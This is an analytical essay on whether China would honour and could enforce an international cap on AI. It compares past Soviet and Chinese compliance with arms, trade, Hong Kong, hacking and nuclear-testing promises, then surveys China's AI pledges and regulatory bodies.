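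Deputies delayed the fuel tax and the property law when officials were divided and the top leader had not staked his authority on the outcome. Those cases are weak evidence of what deputies would do if Xi wanted something badly. Under an AI cap, they might report that it was hurting companies in Shenzhen, or delay a domestic AI law while ministries argued over it. Nothing in their record suggests that they would discover a secret military project, or object if they did.

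### How long Xi's word could last

A leader who expects to stay in office for a long time would suffer longer from breaking a promise than a president near the end of a term, which gives him one more reason to keep it. Suppose breaking an AI cap would bring a leader an immediate gain of 30, but once other governments found out, he would lose 6 a year from their distrust for as long as he stayed in office. A president with two years left would break the promise because he would lose only 12, while a leader with 15 years left would lose 90 and so would keep it, even if none of his colleagues could punish him.

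Xi had more of this advantage in 2018 than he does now. He is 73, and another full term would take him to 79. With four years left, he would lose only 24 in the example, so he would do better by cheating. A party that expected to govern for another fifty years might care about China's reputation long after its leader had stopped, but this would help only if the party had a say in the decision.

Foreign governments also have to consider what happens to China's promise if Xi goes. If he had a 5 percent chance each year of dying or losing power, there would be about a 40 percent chance that a promise resting on him alone would lose his backing that way within ten years of signing. If the leadership really did decide collectively, his departure would matter much less, because most of the people who had agreed to the cap would still be in power.

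The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027. Observers widely expect Xi to seek a fourth term (Loo, 2026, *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*). Few expect him to name a successor there. Joseph Torigian, a historian of the Chinese and Soviet elites, told NPR that nobody knows exactly what Xi will do when he is ready to step down.

Xi has also dismantled the arrangements that once prepared an heir. The vice presidency used to be an apprenticeship for the top job, and Czin notes that it now goes to officials on their way to retirement. Xi has kept other civilians off the military commission, so his successor will start with few allies in the army. Czin expects the successor to struggle to hold on to power and probably not last long.

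Naming an heir would create a different problem, because Xi would have to give him enough power to survive later but not enough to threaten Xi now. Most of the people the party lined up for the top job before Hu ended up purged, arrested or dead. An ambitious official may therefore prefer not to look like the next leader, which makes it harder for foreigners to get to know him.

Frantz and her co-authors cite research showing that personalization tends to keep leaders in office longer and make their regimes less likely to survive their departure. A contested succession is more likely than the regime's collapse, but it would still threaten an AI agreement. Rivals for the leadership might attack the cap as a concession to the Americans, and whoever controlled the most advanced AI systems might hope to use them against the others. A new leader who needed calm abroad might keep the cap, or tighten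 it, while he dealt with his enemies at home.

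## How China and the Soviet Union kept past promises

Nobody can yet test a theory about Xi's successors, but historians know the outcomes of many older promises by communist governments. The two Soviet and four Chinese promises discussed here differed in form, in how much outsiders could see, and in how much the government stood to gain by cheating. A ruling party controlled the state in all six cases, so the difference between democracy and dictatorship can't explain why some promises lasted longer than others.

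### Germ weapons and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty that bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Moscow signed the convention and then expanded its germ weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, and used it to help turn diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, so the Soviet Union stood to gain a weapon that its main rival had given up. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too.

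Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader at the time, had come to power by helping to remove Khrushchev, so he knew his colleagues could remove him too. That risk did not protect the convention, because the senior officials who knew about the programme had approved it or were running it, and many others, including Soviet diplomats, knew little or nothing about it.

Outsiders got one strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the details of the program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

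If the programme employed an average of 30,000 people for 15 years, it had one such defector in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with a staff of 500 would have about a 0.1 percent chance of losing one in a given year. Chinese engineers travel much more than Soviet weapons scientists could, so the chance in China is probably higher.

The Soviet Union faced little punishment even after the programme was exposed. American and British leaders raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, but they did so privately, partly to avoid endangering their other agreements with him, and the programme continued. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

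In those same years, Gorbachev was keeping a different promise, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and President Reagan signed in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side's inspectors counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction and visited bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where they checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

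This promise may also have held for reasons besides the inspections. Cheating would have gained Moscow little, because it still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons that could reach the United States. It also badly wanted to get rid of the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could have hit Soviet targets within minutes. And Gorbachev, unlike Brezhnev, was trying to cut military spending and end the Cold War. His power over his colleagues made the promise easier to keep, as when he overruled generals who objected to giving up the SS-23, a missile whose range they said was too short for the treaty to cover.

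Comparing the two treaties therefore cannot isolate the effect of inspections. But Gorbachev's government obeyed one while breaking the other, so neither his character nor the party's institutions can fully explain the difference in compliance.

Inspection rights under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. American officials say Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile in 2008. They accused Moscow publicly in 2014, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge and said that American missile defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes a broader decline in Russian compliance in recent years. By then, inspections had ended, Russia had lost its ruling party, and Vladimir Putin had gathered much more personal power than Brezhnev ever had. Any of these changes could help explain the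 later breach.

### China's bargain with the World Trade Organization

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after 15 years of talks. In return for more secure access to foreign markets, it promised to lower its tariffs, open industries such as banking to foreign firms, change laws that conflicted with WTO rules, and report its subsidies. Other members could bring a case against China before a panel of trade experts. If China lost and still didn't comply, they could raise tariffs on its goods.

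The Chinese government says it has kept its promises. Its 2018 white paper says that officials reviewed more than 2,300 national laws and regulations and 190,000 local ones, and that by 2010 China had cut its average tariff from 15.3 to 9.8 percent, as promised. These changes were large, and foreigners could check most of them by reading the laws or paying the tariffs.

Promises that depended on officials' discretion were kept less reliably. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled that China had discriminated against foreign companies in card-payment processing. Beijing changed its rules, but American Express got a licence to clear local payments only in 2020, and Mastercard only in 2023. The legal scholar Timothy Webster has described China's response to such rulings as "paper compliance". China usually removes the offending rule, but this may do little to open the market.

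The WTO's penalties also make temporary breaches attractive. Suppose a banned subsidy is worth 5 units a year to China, and another country needs four years to win a case and get the subsidy removed. China keeps the 20 units and pays nothing, because the WTO doesn't normally order compensation for past harm. The threat of higher tariffs affects only whether China continues the subsidy after losing. China dropped its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets, in 2015 after losing a case over them, but the limits had by then been in force for years.

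China's record of keeping its WTO promises is weakest on subsidies. Members are supposed to report them regularly, but China did not report any by local governments until 2016. A cheap loan from a state-owned bank is also hard to classify, since the bank may be making an ordinary business decision or following an order from the party. Local officials who wanted jobs and tax revenue had good reason not to disclose the help they gave, and nobody in Beijing was likely to lose office over it.

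Dodge and Hochberg say that China has consistently ignored or avoided the burdens of trade agreements while taking the benefits. Their only concrete example is an article about the decline of Lucent, an American telecoms equipment maker. Their description fits China's subsidies fairly well, but not its tariff cuts or the changes it made after losing cases.

Premier Zhu Rongji already wanted many of the reforms, and he used the agreement to push them past reluctant ministries and state-owned firms. Exporters also stood to lose if other countries retaliated. These domestic interests help explain why China kept the promises it did, but no legislature or court forced the leadership to comply.

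Beijing points out that the United States has a poor record of its own. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases after December 2019. The next year, a panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the body it had helped to disable, so the ruling was left without effect.

### Fifty years for Hong Kong

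In the Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China in 1997. China said the city would have a high degree of autonomy, with its own courts and freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and that its way of life would stay the same for 50 years. Both governments registered the declaration with the United Nations as a treaty, but it contained no procedure for settling disputes or penalty for a breach.

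For some years, people in Hong Kong had a limited veto. In 2003 about half a million marched against a security bill. A pro-business party then withdrew its support, leaving the city's government without the votes to pass it. This was a little like the arrangement North and Weingast described in England, because some of the people who would have suffered from the breach could help block it.

Beijing bypassed that veto in 2020, after a year of huge and sometimes violent protests. The National People's Congress approved the plan for a national security law by 2,878 votes to 1, and its standing committee passed the law unanimously on 30 June. Hong Kong's legislature did not vote, and the public saw the full text only when the law took effect.

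The law set penalties of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. It let mainland security agencies operate openly in Hong Kong and gave the city's leader a say in which judges could hear security cases. The following year, Beijing cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. In 2024 a court sentenced 45 opposition politicians and activists to prison for organising an unofficial primary election.

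Britain called the security law a clear and serious breach of the declaration. Chinese officials deny this. They say the policies for Hong Kong were China's own and that Britain has had no right to supervise them since 1997. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman said the declaration was a historical document with no practical significance. Officials also argue that the new law restored order and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security legislation its constitution required. But besides Chinese sovereignty, the declaration promised freedoms and judicial independence, which are very hard to reconcile with the changes since 2020.

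China made its changes in Hong Kong publicly, so better inspections wouldn't have saved this promise. It failed because the foreign penalty was small compared with the control Beijing thought it would gain. The United States ended Hong Kong's special trade treatment and imposed sanctions on several officials. Britain offered nearly three million residents a route to citizenship. Beijing disliked the offer, but some of the people who left were its critics.

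Hong Kong had also become less important to China. Its economy was about 18 percent as large as the mainland's in 1997, but less than 3 percent by 2020. This fits the problem Magaloni, Boix and Svolik describe, since China had grown much stronger compared with the people relying on its word. The breach also came two years after Xi removed the presidential term limits, which fits the theory that personalist rulers make weaker promises. But Deng sent troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, when the party's leadership was more collective, so it isn't clear that another general secretary would have tolerated the protests of 2019.

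### Hacking for profit

In September 2015, Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support others who did. This was a political pledge, with no treaty or inspectors. It left both countries free to spy on each other for military and diplomatic purposes.

The United States had already begun to act against Chinese hacking. It charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, and shortly before Xi's visit American officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions on Chinese firms. Xi's colleagues had little reason to punish him for breaking the promise, since Chinese companies benefited from the stolen secrets.

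The security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers it linked to China tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the next day. But in June 2016 another firm, FireEye, published a study of 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and found that successful break-ins had fallen by about 90 percent in two years.

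The two reports are compatible, because hacking can fall a lot without stopping. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption at the time, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. American indictments and the threat of sanctions may have helped too. China may also have moved the work to more skilled hackers whose break-ins FireEye didn't detect.

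By late 2018 American officials were saying China had broken the pledge. That December, prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies that managed other firms' computer systems. China's foreign ministry called the accusations fabricated. It said China had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets, and that the United States was a major hacker.

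The trade war had begun earlier that year. If China had refrained from hacking to avoid American penalties, it had less reason to hold back once it faced tariffs anyway. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows what orders the hackers received.

The pledge was also hard to check because it banned hacking for one purpose and allowed it for others. Dodge and Hochberg cite a recent campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and governments, and broke into roughly four. Someone who discovers a break-in like these can't easily tell whether the hackers wanted to help a Chinese company or to gather ordinary intelligence. A ban on one military use of AI could have the same weakness if other uses of the same system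 remained legal.

### Small explosions at Lop Nur

China carried out its last acknowledged nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two months later. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it first, including China and the United States, haven't done so. Weitz explains in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* that each nuclear power except North Korea has instead adopted its own informal moratorium and expects the others to observe theirs.

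China made a sacrifice when it stopped testing nuclear weapons. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China only 45. Wu argues in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that the ban held back China's warhead technology, particularly reliability and new designs. But China kept testing for several years after the United States and Russia had paused, and signed the ban only when it had finished its own series of tests.

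For decades, the American government did not accuse China of breaking the ban. In 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not call this a violation. In a speech in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the department's top arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields equal to hundreds of tons of TNT. These were the most far-reaching American accusations since 1996, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM.

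DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that came from Lop Nur, China's test site, about 450 miles away. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

Independent monitors are much less sure than the United States that China conducted a nuclear test. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the treaty organisation's stations picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said that its data alone could not show what had caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that either an explosion or a natural earthquake could have produced, and said it could neither confirm nor refute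 the American claim.

Satellite pictures haven't settled the matter either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez looked for signs of a test at the site. According to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026), their study was inconclusive, and a test could have taken place somewhere the pictures did not cover.

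DiNanno said that China had tried to hide its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities, which muffle the shock. A formula that seismologists often use for explosions in hard rock shows why this matters:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tons)

If the event was an ordinary explosion, a magnitude of 2.75 implies a yield of about 5 tons. A cavity in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a US National Academy of Sciences study that Liang cites, so an explosion in a cavity could have had a real yield of 100 to 200 tons. These figures are rough, especially for such a small event, and they assume that it was an explosion.

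The treaty organisation can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere in the world. Experts think it may detect explosions of a few tons or less at well-studied sites like Lop Nur. China could therefore hide only fairly small tests, and perhaps couldn't be sure of hiding those, because nobody can predict exactly how well an underground cavity will muffle a blast.

The National Academy's study found that even tests below 100 tons would help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country improve its warhead designs. If the alleged test produced only a tiny nuclear reaction, China would have learned less from it.

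Beijing calls the accusation groundless. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said China had "always adhered" to the moratorium and had never violated the treaty. A foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of inventing a pretext for its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis" with other countries. Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026) reports that Yeaw has since said the suspected Chinese tests justify American preparations.

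The Americans have a motive to exaggerate, but their suspicions began years before Trump's announcement. China has also made those suspicions harder to dispel. In 2020, American officials complained that China was withholding data from monitoring stations on its territory. According to the Star Tribune, Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada.

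The treaty provides for inspections that might settle the dispute, but only after it comes into force. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China's legislature has never voted on it, so both countries share the blame for the lack of inspectors.

China has recently shown some interest in openness. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN report that Chinese officials first proposed the visits, which might include American nuclear laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. American and Chinese officials have also met quietly this year to discuss the testing allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). When Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, but their statement included no steps to limit weapons.

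Judging by the public evidence, China has almost certainly carried out no large nuclear tests for 30 years, even though the ban left it far behind the United States. It may have carried out small ones. An AI cap could produce the same kind of uncertainty if inspectors could rule out a huge secret data centre but not a modest one.

### Is China's arms control record poor?

McGuire, who doubts that Beijing would honour an AI agreement, writes that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control promises, but he doesn't name one that it has broken.

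The U.S. State Department must report every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control promises. It calls a proven breach of a binding agreement a "violation", and uses "compliance concern" when it has reason for suspicion but the facts or the law remain uncertain. For political pledges, it uses "adherence" instead of "compliance". The department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) gives China its own chapter under only one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Earlier editions raised concerns about Chinese military research on toxins. They concluded that Russia and North Korea had active germ weapons programmes, but did not conclude this about China.

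The same report did not mention Chinese nuclear tests, although it repeated an accusation against Russia, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Ten months later, DiNanno said that the United States knew of such tests. American officials may have got new evidence, or they may have decided to publish a judgement they had kept secret. The report has classified annexes, so the omission from the public version is weak evidence that the government had no suspicions.

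These reports are also one government's view of its rivals. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. The 2025 edition found that the United States had complied with all its obligations, as one would expect from a self-assessment. If even this source reports mostly concerns about China and few firm findings, "poor" seems too strong for the public record.

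Scholars describe China's record of keeping its promises on weapons exports as more uneven. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), traced a gradual tightening of Chinese policy between 1980 and 2004 and gave American diplomacy much of the credit. In 1997, for example, China promised Washington that it would start no new nuclear projects with Iran. It cancelled the sale of a uranium plant and largely kept its word. China wanted American nuclear technology in return, which the United States could withhold if China cheated.

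China's promises about missiles were less reliable. In the early 1990s it agreed to follow international limits on missile exports, but American officials found that it had sent missiles or parts to Pakistan, and they imposed sanctions. Beijing disputed the findings and later made narrower promises. Chinese companies continued to sell missile technology, perhaps sometimes without the leadership's approval.

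McGuire is more convincing when he says that China has long refused limits on its own weapons. Wu agrees, and explains that Chinese leaders came to see arms control as a way for stronger countries to keep China weak. China's nuclear stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, but this broke no promise, because Beijing had never agreed to a ceiling. Refusing to sign an agreement is a different problem from cheating on one, and might even be a sign that a government takes the agreements it does sign seriously.

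### Promises that a country would have kept anyway

A country's record of keeping agreements may show little about whether a promise can restrain it, because countries often sign agreements that require only what they already plan to do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this objection in 1996 to studies that had found high rates of compliance with treaties.

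Suppose that 60 out of 100 countries don't want a certain weapon and 40 do. A treaty bans it, and 55 of the countries that don't want the weapon sign, along with five that do. None of the 60 builds the weapon, but four-fifths of the 40 do, whether or not they signed.

In this example, the treaty did not change any country's behaviour. It still seems to have made a huge difference, because 56 of the 60 signatories (93 percent) comply, while only 12 of the 40 other countries (30 percent) go without the weapon.

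Beth Simmons found that countries which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions were more likely to avoid such restrictions. When Jana von Stein accounted for the conditions that lead countries to accept the rule, most of the rule's apparent effect disappeared.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable, and that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. The Soviet Union broke a binding treaty on germ weapons, while China has at least mostly observed an informal moratorium on nuclear tests.

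The best evidence comes from promises that governments later had reason to break. The INF Treaty and China's tariff cuts are weaker evidence, because Gorbachev and Zhu wanted much of what they promised. Chinese hacking began to fall before China's pledge to curb it, so the pledge can't have caused the whole decline. China's moratorium on nuclear testing is more informative, because more tests would have helped its weapons designers. So is its promise on Hong Kong, which China had economic reasons to keep for years but broke once its leaders saw a threat to their control.

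Undetected cheating creates the opposite error. In 1985 an outsider without access to secret intelligence might have concluded that the Soviet Union was probably keeping its promise on germ weapons. Some of China's promises may likewise look better kept today than they will when its archives open.

### Which explanations fit

| Promise | What outsiders could see | Gain from breaking it | Outcome | Best explanation |
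|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons, 1972 | Very little | A weapon the United States had given up | Broken on a large scale | No inspections and little punishment |
| Soviet missiles, 1987 | Nearly all the banned missiles | Small | Kept until after the Soviet collapse | Low gain, backed by inspections |
| China and the WTO, 2001 | Laws and tariffs, but few subsidies | Moderate | Partly kept | Reformers' own aims and the threat of retaliation |
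| Hong Kong, 1984 | Almost everything | Political control | Broken by 2020, which Beijing denies | Weak foreign penalty |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Some break-ins, but seldom their purpose | Large | Fewer detected break-ins, then new accusations | Threat of sanctions, which later lost force |
| Nuclear testing, 1996 | Large explosions, but not all small ones | Modest for small tests | No large tests, small ones disputed | Monitoring and fear that others would test |

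Incentives and inspection explain these cases better than the ruling party's strength does. Brezhnev's colleagues could have removed him, but his government cheated on a huge scale. Xi's colleagues have much less power over him, but no one has shown that China has carried out a large nuclear test under him.

Personal rule may have weakened China's more recent promises. Hong Kong lost its autonomy under Xi, and the hacking accusations returned after he had consolidated power. But China was also much richer and stronger by then, and its relations with the United States were much worse. Six cases are too few to separate these causes.

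Senior party officials did not punish a leader for deceiving foreigners in any of these cases. The closest thing to a revolt by the elite came in August 1991, when the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and several others tried to remove Gorbachev. They acted mainly to stop a new treaty that would have weakened Moscow's control over the Soviet republics, but some also resented his arms agreements because they thought he had conceded too much.

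## Could Beijing carry out a promise to limit AI?

China's nuclear weapons scientists work for the state, so the government can halt nuclear tests by telling them to stop. AI is harder to control, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train many of the country's best models. To keep a promise to limit AI, Beijing would need these companies, the local governments that support them and its own army to obey. It hasn't yet promised anything that demanding.

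### What China has said and agreed

China's most specific pledge is about nuclear weapons. In November 2023, American officials hoped that Presidents Xi and Biden would agree to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command and control. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* explains that China wasn't ready to commit, even in a non-binding statement. The United States had already adopted the rule for its own weapons, so Beijing may have felt it would get nothing new in return.

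A year later, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this after the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the autumn summits of 2026, calls this affirmation the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

The Lima pledge is political, with no inspectors and no penalty for a breach. It also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still pick the targets or issue a warning to a general that enemy missiles were on the way. Few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war, so both countries might have kept to this limit without the pledge.

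The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the change of American president. Xi and President Trump revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had already said much the same, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). But Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no formal statement.

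The Beijing summit produced no joint statement or signed agreements (Salát, *Much Ado About Nothing*). On other subjects too, each government referred to agreements that the other did not immediately confirm (Mulrenan, *US presidency*, 2026).

The Washington summit in September left a clearer record. Both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a round of AI talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The Chinese text still used "AI", even though the White House said Xi had agreed to the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

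After the two men met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced a more ambitious agreement. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that the leaders agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An autonomous drone that attacked a single patrol boat would break the first version, but perhaps not the second.

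China's written account includes no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is a goal for both countries, and it does not include the word "military". Beijing could therefore deny having made an agreement in Shenzhen if an American official later accused China of breaking it.

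Xi had used similar language in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him as saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese officials study such speeches for guidance, so this one may influence policy at home, but it gave foreign governments nothing to enforce.

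In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised to test their models for severe dangers, be open about what the models can do and set up internal safety teams. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found these very similar to the commitments that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul that May. But the companies in Seoul also agreed to set red lines, which are levels of danger at which they would take further steps. The Chinese commitments put much less emphasis on these.

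The Chinese pledge had some official support, because the industry alliance behind it takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Singer notes that the alliance's earlier pledges became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But DeepSeek was missing when companies renewed the commitments in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. By then, none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

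Nothing in any of these statements limits how much computing power anyone in China may use to train a model.

### How a promise would become an order

A 1990 law requires the standing committee of the National People's Congress to ratify political treaties, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese laws, and any treaty whose parties agree that it must be ratified. American negotiators could therefore insist that the text require ratification. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements by itself.

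Ratification provides a useful public record of what China has accepted, but it does little to stop China from leaving. The committee that ratifies a treaty can also vote to withdraw from it, and the legislature has rarely blocked a top leader.

China's constitution doesn't specify how treaties take effect at home, so the government usually writes new rules to carry them out. For the treaty banning chemical weapons, the State Council issued regulations on dangerous chemicals in 1995, and the standing committee ratified the treaty a year later. Even a ratified treaty capping AI would need similar rules to set the limit, make companies report their chips and punish those that lied.

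The party leadership would probably decide the policy before any of this happened, then send instructions to ministries, provinces and state-owned firms. The party also has committees inside many private companies and research institutes, which could pass on its orders. Outsiders often never see these instructions. A secret directive could exempt one laboratory from the cap without changing the public rules.

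The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices what people say online, is mainly responsible for day-to-day control of AI services. Companies generally have to file a chatbot or similar service with the CAC and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. Asia Society describes this system as the main form of clearance for generative AI.

However, the 2023 rules behind the system don't cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A company could train a model far above an agreed cap and use it only internally without having to file. To enforce the cap, Beijing would have to start licensing the training itself, or the data centres where it happens.

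Much of the checking would then fall to local governments, which approve land and electricity for data centres and often subsidise them.

| Step | Could outsiders see it? | How could Beijing reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Yes | With another vote, also in public |
| National law or regulation | Yes, apart from some technical standards | By amending it, or by quietly ceasing to enforce it |
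| Party directive | Often not | With a new directive, possibly secret |
| Licensing | Partly, because regulators publish lists of approved services | By granting exemptions |
| Local enforcement | Only partly | By no longer sending inspectors |

Foreign governments would notice if Beijing repealed a law or left the treaty, but they could easily miss a change at the lower levels of the table, where officials would decide whether the limits applied to a particular building.

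### The power to stop a company

The best argument that Beijing could enforce a cap is that it has stopped powerful companies before. In November 2020, regulators halted the sale of shares in Ant Group, the payments company founded by the billionaire Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest of its kind in history.

The Manus case shows that this power can extend beyond China's borders. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, was founded by Chinese entrepreneurs and had moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry opened a review the next month, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, later blocked the deal.

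Few governments could have done this to a company based in another country. The founders still had ties to China, and Beijing didn't have to persuade an independent court first. Asia Society sees the NDRC's role in cases like this as a sign of its growing influence over technology policy that affects national security. When the stakes are high, the NDRC can step in over the commerce ministry.

But blocking a sale is easier than enforcing a cap on training. A sale is a single event with a foreign buyer, and everyone can see whether it has gone through, while a cap would require officials to keep checking thousands of computers for years.

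China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because miners also fill buildings with specialised computers that use a lot of electricity. In mid-2021 Beijing ordered a crackdown, and several provinces shut their mines within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining was zero in July and August but back at about 22 percent in September.

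Some of those miners probably never stopped and only disguised their location during the summer. Others seem to have started again in secret. The government had quickly closed most of a large industry, but enough of it survived to make China the second-largest mining country.

A huge AI training run would be harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine because it usually needs thousands of expensive chips with very fast connections between them, while a miner can scatter machines among small sites. There are also far fewer companies to watch. Beijing could probably stop its best-known AI companies from training the largest models, but it might have much more trouble enforcing a low cap across hundreds of smaller data centres.

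### Why orders might not get through

Officials can enforce a limit only if they can tell when a company has crossed it. Asia Society argues that China and the United States both have an "expertise-authority gap," in which the people who know how to test advanced models can't compel companies to act, and the officials who can don't know enough about the models.

Authority over AI in China is spread among many organisations. The Cyberspace Administration of China controls online services, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets industrial standards, the National Development and Reform Commission plans data centres, and two security ministries deal with hacking and spying. None specialises in judging the risks of the most advanced models. Asia Society thinks this division is partly deliberate, because Xi has balanced AI responsibilities among several senior leaders instead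 of giving them all to one.

The expertise is mostly in universities and state-backed laboratories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published a method for managing the risks of advanced models and has tested Chinese and foreign ones. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents such institutions abroad, is a network with no power to regulate. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that it had no dedicated staff or budget.

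The diplomats who sign an agreement may be unable to carry it out, because the foreign ministry can't give orders to the NDRC, the security ministries or the army. Asia Society says the Geneva talks failed mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, instead of institutions with technical knowledge and authority over AI. An American delegation would learn more about China's intentions from whom China sent than from what its diplomats said. The presence of a senior NDRC official or someone close to Xi would be a good sign.

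Companies can also be slow to comply. The National Data Administration, which Beijing created in 2023, has tried to inventory the data that big technology firms hold. Asia Society reports that the firms have resisted because the data is valuable to them. They might be just as slow to give officials a full list of their AI chips, although Beijing would probably push harder for a list that a treaty required.

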